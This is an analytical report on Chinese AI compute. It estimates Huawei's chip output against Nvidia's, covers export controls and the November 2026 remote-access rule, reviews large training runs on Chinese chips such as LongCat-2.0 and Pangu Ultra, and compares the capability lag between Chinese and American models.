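Revenue gives another estimate of how many AI chips Huawei sells. Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, and the company expects about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Dividing by the price of a chip gives about 560,000 chips in 2025 and between 730,000 and a million in 2026. If the revenue includes servers and networks, the true numbers are lower.

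The table converts these estimates into B200s, counting a 910C as a third of a B200 and the older 910B as a sixth.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Huawei chips | Equivalent in B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Lutnick's testimony | 200,000 | 67,000 |
| 2025 | Reported target | 400,000 | 67,000–133,000 |
| 2025 | Revenue | 560,000 | 190,000 |
| 2025 | Monthly rate for the 910C | 600,000 | 200,000 |
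| 2025 | Aggressive assumption | 800,000 | 270,000 |
| 2026 | Revenue | 730,000–1 million | 240,000–330,000 |
| 2026 | Half of Chinese shipments | 1.06 million | 350,000 |
| 2026 | Aggressive assumption | 2 million | 670,000 |

Huawei's entire 2025 production was thus enough for between two-thirds of a cluster like RAND's and nearly three such clusters. Its 2026 production would be enough for two to seven. One developer could therefore build such a cluster if it received a large part of China's supply, but Chinese chips go to dozens of developers, who also need them to serve customers.

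The figures for 2026 are probably too high, because many of the chips are no longer 910Cs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI does. On that measure, the Ascend 950 in Huawei's Atlas 950 system is about a third slower than the 910C. If all the chips that year were 950s, the range would fall to the equivalent of 160,000 to 440,000 B200s.

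Nvidia produces far more computing power than Huawei. If the Council on Foreign Relations' percentages are right and each Huawei chip equals a third of a B200, Nvidia produced the equivalent of about five million B200s in 2025 and will produce almost 17 million in 2026. Huawei's share would then be between 1% and 4% in 2026, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. Google's own chips add to the leader's total, and their combined computing power doubled from one quarter of 2026 to the next.

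Huawei is not yet catching up with Nvidia either. Under the aggressive assumptions, its output grows from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027, but its computing power as a percentage of Nvidia's falls from 5% to 2%. Even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not reach half of Nvidia's output, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A slowdown of Moore's law would remove only the part of Nvidia's growth that comes from better chips.

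### "One tenth" and "millions"

Dwarkesh Patel said that China produces about a tenth of the FLOPs that the United States does, and Huang replied that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. Patel was talking about computing power and Huang about units. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship over two million accelerators in 2026 and have about 13% of the world market. If each does a third of the work of a foreign one, their share of the computing power would be about 5%. So China can ship millions of chips in a year and still produce much less than a tenth of the computing power.

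People also count different things. A 910C contains two dies, so three million dies make 1.5 million chips. Some figures cover one year, while others cover everything Huawei has ever shipped, including older and weaker models. A country's production also differs from what it owns. RAND estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, with the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought included in China's total. China's production alone seems to be less than a tenth of America's.

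### Chips from abroad

Much of China's computing power has come from outside its own factories. One of the largest sources was TSMC, which unknowingly made chips for Huawei after another Chinese company ordered them on Huawei's behalf. According to RAND, TSMC made about three million 7 nm dies before the deception came to light; Blablová and Rahman put the number at over two million. Those totals are enough for between 330,000 and 500,000 B200-equivalents, more than any estimate of Huawei's production in 2025.

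#### Licensed imports

In 2024 Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, most of them weakened to comply with American rules, and Huawei made about 200,000. The rules have changed several times since. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory, in return for 25% of the proceeds, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* (2026). In May 2026 American officials approved sales to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled because Chinese authorities had not cleared them, according to Forkast.

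A million H200s would provide as much computing power as about 440,000 B200s, which is probably more than Huawei's whole output in 2026. Beijing didn't let them in because it wants companies to replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones, and it seems willing to accept a shortage for the sake of its own industry. Some of China's lack of chips is therefore its own choice, which weakens Zvi Mowshowitz's inference from the empty data centres that export controls alone are holding China back. Huang's view that China has enough chips is still hard to accept, because Huawei could hardly have raised its prices so sharply without a shortage.

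#### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggled chips are much smaller, usually in the tens of thousands a year. More recently, Reuters examined over 150 Chinese documents, such as procurement notices and building contracts, and found projects worth more than $3 billion that depend on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America. If all $3 billion had gone on B200s at $35,000 each, it would have bought only about 86,000, and the sum also covers buildings and power supply. Smuggling can equip one or two good laboratories, but it can't make up for the difference between Huawei and Nvidia.

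#### Renting abroad

Renting has probably been more important. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among the world's importers of advanced AI chips from the early 2020s. A Chinese company could not lawfully buy these chips, but it could apparently rent time on them in a data centre abroad. Renting is almost as good as owning for training a model, because the developer can send its data and program over the internet and get the finished model back.

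Nvidia's accounts suggest how large this business may be. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or about 8%, in the three months to 26 July 2026. Yet Huang, then chief executive, had said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Both can be true if Chinese companies bought the chips for data centres abroad, which is the most likely explanation because the H200 deals were stalled at the time. At $35,000 each, $7.9 billion would buy about 225,000 B200s. The real number is lower because Nvidia also sells networking equipment and other products. Even so, Chinese companies may have bought nearly as much computing power from Nvidia in those three months as Huawei makes in a year, using the low end of the estimates for Huawei.

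### The American rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, moved to restrict foreign rental of advanced chips in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

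Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company from China, or from another country under an American arms embargo, access to a large amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. The threshold is about 330 for B200s, so RAND's cluster of 100,000 is about 300 times the limit.

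The threshold covers a single data centre or several that share computing work. A Chinese developer could still rent small clusters in many places, provided the clusters worked separately. Such clusters would be enough to test ideas or answer users' questions. Sites that train one model together, for instance with DiLoCo, would probably count as sharing work.

The rule has several other parts:

- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027.
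- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, except those for companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception for approved companies.
- Factories face stricter checks on whose chips they make. This should make it harder for Huawei to order from TSMC through another company again.
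- Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the company files a notice with BIS.

BIS decides on licences case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many it grants. The rule may also face a court challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over such services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, National Law Review reports.

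Enforcement also requires knowing who the customers are. Exporters must check the records of the data centres they supply, and a data centre that won't identify its customers counts as a warning sign. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use. The Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, over possible smuggling, according to a New York Times report cited by Observer. Nobody could measure the rule's effect by the end of 2026, but if it works, Chinese developers will depend much more on chips at home while Huawei is short of memory.

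### What would loosen the limit

More HBM would help Huawei most, because SMIC can make more dies than Huawei can turn into finished chips. CXMT expects to expand HBM3E production in 2027, and a plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging it is due by the end of 2026. If CXMT's yield rose from 25% to SK hynix's 70%, it would get 2.8 times as many working stacks from the same number of attempts. Higher yields could therefore add as much output as several new factories, though nobody knows how long CXMT will take to achieve those yields.

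Chipmakers can also save HBM for training. Chips that only run models can use the ordinary memory found in phones and laptops, though this makes them slower. Some Chinese companies are already designing such chips.

Political decisions could have a quicker effect than any of this. China could clear the H200s that American officials have approved, or the United States could grant licences for foreign data centres. Allowing SK hynix, Samsung and Micron to sell HBM to China again would help most directly, because Huawei could pair it with dies that SMIC can already make. But HBM is in short supply worldwide, and Chinese buyers would have to compete with Nvidia for it.

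Epoch AI expects the shortage of Chinese HBM to ease by 2030. The weaker performance of each Huawei chip would then become the main limit, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia. SMIC's capacity would also matter more, because a follower with plenty of memory but weak chips needs many wafers. Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap to close even if Huawei keeps to its plans and the Chinese memory makers meet their targets.

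## What has been built and trained on older chips so far?

China has built some of the world's fastest supercomputers from processors it designed itself, and since 2024 its companies have trained language models on Chinese chips. Catching up here means completing a training run as large as the leader's. The largest known run on Chinese chips is about as large as the one that produced GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

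### Supercomputers as a precedent

China's Sunway TaihuLight led the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers four times in 2016 and 2017, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). It reached 93 petaFLOP/s on Linpack, the test used for the ranking, which involves solving a huge set of linear equations. Its successor, the new Sunway, has over 100,000 Chinese processors. Each can do 13.8 trillion FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), so 102,400 of them have a theoretical speed of 1.4 exaFLOP/s.

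In June 2026 a new machine in Shenzhen, LineShine, took first place with 2.198 exaFLOP/s. It is almost 24 times as fast as TaihuLight and a fifth faster than El Capitan, the fastest American machine in the ranking. LineShine has 13.79 million cores in about 45,000 processors, which Huawei probably designed (Maruccia, 2026, *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*). It draws 42.2 megawatts (InfoCity, 2026, *Китайский суперкомпьютер LineShine преодолел рубеж производительности в 2 Эфлопс*). It was still first in November (Ma, 2026, *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*).

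These machines show that Chinese engineers can make tens of thousands of their own processors work together on one problem. But scientific computing differs from training language models. Simulations of weather or aircraft usually need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over many steps, while language models can train on 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. On a version of Linpack that allows shorter numbers, LineShine came only fourth, at 7.92 exaFLOP/s, according to ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026). About 3,500 Nvidia B200s would match that speed at their 16-bit peak. LineShine also does roughly a twelfth as much of this arithmetic per watt, although its power figure covers the whole machine and Nvidia's covers only the chip.

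Training also moves data differently from many simulations, in which each processor handles one region of space and exchanges results mostly with its neighbours. Training combines gradients from the whole cluster in every step. The new Sunway's network is poorly suited to this, because each group of 256 connections to processors shares only 48 connections to the rest of the machine. If all the processors in a group send data out of it at once, each gets less than a fifth of its usual bandwidth.

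Data movement slows scientific work too. On HPCG, a test that resembles real simulations more closely than Linpack, LineShine reached 22 petaFLOP/s, or 1% of its Linpack speed. El Capitan did no better. So a machine's TOP500 rank is a poor guide to how well it would train a language model.

#### Training models on the new Sunway

Some researchers have tried to train language models on the new Sunway anyway. In 2022 Zixuan Ma and colleagues presented BaGuaLu, a system for training what they called "brain scale" models on over 37 million cores (cited in *FlexMoE*, 2023). Each Sunway processor has 390 cores and 96 gigabytes of memory, according to *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), so BaGuaLu used about 95,000 processors with a total of about nine petabytes of memory.

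That is enough memory to hold a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters, but the processors are much too slow to train one properly. Their combined peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 5.3 exaFLOP/s, equivalent to 5,300 H100s. Even at 30% utilisation, they would need almost two and a half years to train an ordinary model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. A model's size is therefore weak evidence of how much computing went into it.

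### Language models on Chinese chips

Chinese developers long preferred foreign chips for training. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was Spark 3.5, which the speech-recognition company iFlytek released in January 2024. iFlytek's reasoning model, Spark X1, followed a year later.

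Later developers published more details, which allow a rough estimate of the compute they used:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and about four more operations to learn from the result. Mixture-of-experts models have few active parameters for their size, so training a huge one can take only modest compute.

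The table gives the developers' own figures, apart from the estimates of FLOP.

| Model | Chips | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Utilisation | Developer's claim about quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, April 2025 | 8,192 Ascend | 135 billion (all) | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | – | Competitive with DeepSeek-R1 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | About 6,000 Ascend | 718 billion (39 billion) | – | – | 30% | Comparable to DeepSeek-R1 |
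| TeleChat3-105B, late 2025 | Ascend 910B | 105 billion (4.7 billion) | 15 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | – | Close to "advanced international levels" |
| LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | Over 50,000, maker unnamed | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Over 30% | Comparable to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Xing4.1-Preview, November 2026 | 8,192 Ascend 910C | 285 billion (17 billion) | – | – | – | – |

Huawei's Pangu Ultra took about as much compute to train as LongCat-2.0. It has less than a tenth as many parameters, but it uses all of them for every token. The largest training runs on Chinese chips therefore do not seem to have used more compute in June 2026 than in April 2025, even though the number of chips rose sixfold.

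The two TeleChat and Xing models come from the state-owned operator China Telecom. Its *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes training models on Ascend chips, the largest with more than a trillion parameters. But RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) reports that the company has not shared its efficiency or failure rates, and that no direct comparison with GPT-5 or Claude supports its claim about quality.

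Claims that several of these models are the first or largest of their kind are also doubtful. RCR Wireless calls TeleChat3 China's first large mixture-of-experts series trained entirely on Chinese chips, but Huawei had described Pangu Ultra MoE months earlier. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) calls Xing4.1-Preview the largest downloadable model of this kind, but LongCat-2.0 is also downloadable and more than five times as large. Even if China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview on as many tokens as LongCat-2.0, it would have used only about a third as much compute.

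#### How Huawei reached 30% utilisation

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's team raised the utilisation of its Ascend chips from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30% on about 6,000. Each chip's throughput rose from roughly 150 tokens a second to 240. At the final speed, a three-month run would process about 11 trillion tokens and use 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Huawei's engineers had three main problems. The first was traffic over the slow links between servers. They sent each token's data between servers first, then distributed it to the right experts inside the server, while the chips kept calculating. The second was a shortage of memory on the chips. The engineers moved some intermediate results to the server's ordinary memory until they were needed, and had the chips recalculate others. The third was that some experts received many more tokens than others, so the engineers predicted which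 ones would be busy and spread them over different chips. A better division of the model's layers also cut the share of time that chips spent waiting in the pipeline from 19% to 10.5%.

Huawei also designed the model to suit the chip. It simulated about 10,000 designs and chose one with unusually wide layers, because Ascend chips calculate quickly relative to their bandwidth and wide layers need less data per calculation. It also made the matrix dimensions multiples of 256, so they divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that the chip multiplies. China Telecom likewise redesigned Xing4.1-Preview for the 910C, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). A follower can recover some lost performance this way, but it has less freedom to choose the design that learns best.

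A utilisation of 30% is respectable for a mixture-of-experts model. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) reports an average of 32.9% in tests of a 423-billion-parameter GLM model on up to 12,288 graphics processors. Meta's 98,000 H100s reached about 45% of their rated speed. The earlier example, in which the follower reaches 30% and the leader 40%, is therefore realistic.

### LongCat-2.0

LongCat-2.0 is the strongest evidence so far that a developer can train a large model on tens of thousands of Chinese chips. Meituan, a company best known for delivering food, says it trained the model from scratch on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*.

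Meituan has not named the maker of the chips. Many people suspect Huawei because Meituan acknowledged Huawei's communication software, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's own account. Another clue is that Meituan's supernodes contain up to 48 machines, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. The chips are therefore probably 910Cs, though neither company has confirmed it.

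The supernodes raised training speed by about 30%, which supports the idea that fast links can make up for some of the weakness of individual chips. Meituan also used routines that always add numbers in the same order, so that a repeated calculation should give exactly the same answer. It also checked for bits that had flipped by mistake. When a link failed, software moved traffic to other links, and the repaired link returned to service only after a stress test.

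These measures seem to have worked. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, reports that no training problem ever forced the run back to an earlier saved state. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, by xyzlabs, reports that the company cut daily failures by more than 70% and raised utilisation by half, to over 30%. But the 70% cut is hard to interpret without the starting figure, and Tabbit notes that no third party has verified the numbers.

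Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. If the chips were 910Cs at 30% utilisation, 50,000 of them would do 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten days, but Meituan reported more than a month of training and "millions of accelerator-days". Two million accelerator-days would mean an average of 58 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 8% of a 910C's rated speed, or 16% if Meituan counted each of the 910C's two dies as a chip. Interruptions, a slow start and calculations that the formula leaves out could explain part of the difference. The 30% is probably the run's highest utilisation, not its average.

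#### How good the model is

Meituan compared LongCat-2.0 with American models, using some scores from its own tests and some published by the models' developers. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5, ahead of GPT-5.5 (58.6) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (54.2) but behind Claude Opus 4.8 (69.2). On difficult science questions, it scored 88.9, below all five American models in the comparison, which scored 91.3 to 94.3. The claim that it matches Gemini 3.1 Pro, released four months earlier, is therefore fair for programming but not for difficult science questions.

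Developers outside Meituan used the model heavily before they knew who had made it. It appeared under the name Owl Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and xyzlabs reports that it ranked third there by monthly use. Its popularity is some evidence of quality, but weaker evidence because it was free.

### What the GLM models were trained on

People can easily confuse the chips used to train a model with the chips used to run it. Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips* reports that this model, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, runs on more than 100,000 Chinese chips to answer users' requests. It does not report that Zhipu trained the model on them, which would be much harder than running many separate copies.

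Zhipu's better example of training is GLM-Image, a picture generator. It features in Shen (2026), *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, an article on five models trained on Chinese chips. Shen found that a growing number of Chinese laboratories were experimenting with moving earlier phases of training onto these chips. This matters because pre-training, the early phase in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, usually takes most of the compute. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks.

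### Did DeepSeek train V4 on Ascend chips?

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips at the urging of Chinese officials. It could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. Rumours on social media had claimed that DeepSeek trained its R2 model on Ascend 910Bs, but Blablová and Rahman found no confirmation.

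DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. It had adapted the model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei said that its chips had done some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. Huawei did not say how much. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips. The evidence shows that V4 runs on Ascend chips, but not that DeepSeek pre-trained it on them.

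In June, a team led by Huawei said it had post-trained V4-Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter version, on about 1,000 910Cs (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, which is demanding, but it started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained. James attributes the claim to the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in promoting a local company.

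DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, though the plan is unconfirmed. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited industry sources. Radar Digital's *DeepSeek V5 could be trained with Huawei Ascend 950 in 2027* (2026) describes the plan as moving pre-training to Chinese hardware, which suggests that V4 was probably pre-trained mostly or entirely on Nvidia chips.

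### The software problem

A chip needs software that translates a developer's program into instructions the chip can carry out quickly. Much of this software consists of kernels, small routines for operations such as multiplying two matrices. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is 12 years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and has many more users. A developer who moves from Nvidia to Huawei may therefore have to rewrite kernels, find new errors and tune everything again.

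Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that developers often complained of bugs, crashes and poor documentation in CANN. Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their programs. Many companies chose to run finished models on Ascend chips and save their scarce Nvidia chips for training. Feng found in June 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at running models but still struggling with training (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*).

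Small numerical errors matter more in training because they can spread through all the later steps. TeleChat3's engineers had to check individual operations, and then the whole training process, to make sure that Ascend chips gave results consistent with those from other hardware. A comparison of chip speeds leaves out the time and skilled staff this work requires.

The software has since improved. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools, including kernels for matrix multiplication and for communication between the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, now call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They add that Huawei lacks a leading AI laboratory of its own to show what its chips can do, while DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power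 elsewhere, so each has a strong reason to help the other. Better software lets every existing chip do more, and the cost of writing it doesn't rise with the number of chips.

Chinese developers with access to Nvidia chips still used them in 2026. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model that summer using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, according to The Information (cited in Parekh 2026, *AI*). The American rule of November 2026 threatens this overseas supply, and on 17 November Nvidia announced a complete halt to its sales to China, according to Parekh. More developers may soon have to train on Chinese chips.

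### How large these runs are next to the leader's

Pangu Ultra and LongCat-2.0 each used about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a tenth as much compute as the largest runs of late 2024. If the largest runs have since grown fivefold a year, as Epoch AI's trend suggests, the largest run of mid-2026 used about a hundred times as much compute as LongCat-2.0. The mid-2026 figure is an extrapolation, because leading developers seldom publish the size of their runs.

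The difference in hardware is much smaller. A 910C has about 60% of the performance of an H100, so 50,000 of them would match about 30,000 H100s, nearly a third of the cluster that Meta tested. If Meituan's chips were 910Cs and it could keep them at 30% utilisation for three months, they would do almost 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly nine times what LongCat-2.0 needed. So a Chinese developer could probably match the largest runs of 2024 with an existing cluster, if it could reserve the whole cluster for three months.

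Matching the training runs of 2026 would take many more chips working together than anyone has yet shown with Chinese hardware. *China launches domestically developed 100,000-card AI computing cluster* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Sugon switched on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerator cards in July 2026. Sugon says that developers have adapted more than 300 applications to it, but each of these can run on a small part of the cluster. A single training run on all 100,000 cards would be a much harder test, and would still use only a third as many chips as RAND's example requires.

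## How much of a lead in models does a lead in compute buy?

Catching up here means building a model as capable as the leader's. During 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, even though the United States had ten to sixteen times as much computing power. A compute gap of that size should put the follower about a year behind. Better algorithms and learning from the leader's models probably explain most of why the lag was shorter, but nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

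### Scaling laws

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as developers spend more compute on training. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. No model can have a loss, or prediction error, below 1.69, because the next word is not always predictable. The other two terms are avoidable error. If a developer divides its compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, the avoidable error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable error, and halving that error takes about 90 times as much compute.

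Suppose the leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, and both sides follow the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Developer | Compute (FLOP) | Avoidable error | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10²⁶ | 0.114 | 1.804 | 6.08 |
| Follower with a third | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.135 | 1.825 | 6.20 |
| Follower with a tenth | 10²⁵ | 0.161 | 1.851 | 6.37 |

The last column converts the loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty about the next token, which is 6.08 for the leader's model. With a third of the leader's compute, the follower's model has 18% more avoidable error than the leader's, and with a tenth it has 41% more. Researchers at Epoch AI later corrected the fit, which raises the 41% to about 50%.

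Even small differences like these can matter a lot in long tasks. If the leader's model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it finishes 61% of 100-step tasks without a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37%. The formula doesn't predict these success rates, and it comes from models far smaller than today's. It also assumes a fixed training method, so it doesn't account for a developer finding a better one.

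### Measured lags

To measure a capability lag, an evaluator takes the follower's best model on a given day and finds when the leader last had nothing better. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI used the index to compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This comparison largely overlaps with one between Chinese and American models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

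The American government tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Two other studies cover only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

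| Evaluator | Follower's models | Period | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese | 2023–2025 | Broad | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight | January–May 2026 | Broad | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Broad | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Broad | 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
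| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The four-month lag is the estimate most favorable to followers. Edwards and Emberson repeatedly resampled the test results to estimate each score's uncertainty. They counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, so a model that is probably worse can still count as caught up. When they required the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

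Even with identical scores, the measured lag can vary by several months depending on the starting date. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, just above the 150 of GPT-5, released in August 2025. Counting from GPT-5's release gives a lag of eight and a half months. Counting from November 2025, when the first clearly better American model, Gemini 3 Pro, came out, gives five months. CAISI uses the first method for V4 Pro, counting from the release of GPT-5, the American model it resembles. Epoch AI counts from the day the leader moved ahead.

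A lag in months can also shrink while the gap in capability grows, if progress speeds up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score in the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A Chinese model first matched GPT-4 in May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4's release, when the leader was about four points ahead. In early 2026 the average gap between open and closed models was eight points, but Edwards and Emberson measured a lag of only four months.

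Tests of cyber ability alone show the same range of lags. On 70 short tasks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as the best models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, in which a model must break into a network step by step, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months on such tests. It warns that its result doesn't show whether open models will repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

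### Tests that flatter the follower

Some comparisons show almost no gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3% figure comes from a single set of tests, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

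The difference between two models' percentage scores is a poor measure of the gap between them when both can answer most of the questions. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark suits models from a particular era and that using one fixed set of benchmarks for all models is a mistake. Once a test becomes easy, the leader has little room to improve its score, so the follower's score catches up almost automatically.

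CAISI's method avoids part of this problem by estimating the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each model. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. Solving a hard task counts for more than solving one that every model can do. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean tenfold odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

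Estimates of how far V4 Pro lagged behind American models differed by six months depending on the tests used. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, it looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its own tests before seeing the results, included private ones, and put V4 Pro eight months behind.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
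| Difficult science questions (public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing software (public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs into another language (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (partly private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai ranked it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but in CAISI's private test of translating programs it scored 42% against Opus 4.8's 61%. Developers can tune their models for public tests, sometimes without meaning to, because the questions and answers are online and end up in the training text. American developers do this too, but Epoch AI reports evidence that open models' scores drop more on private tests.

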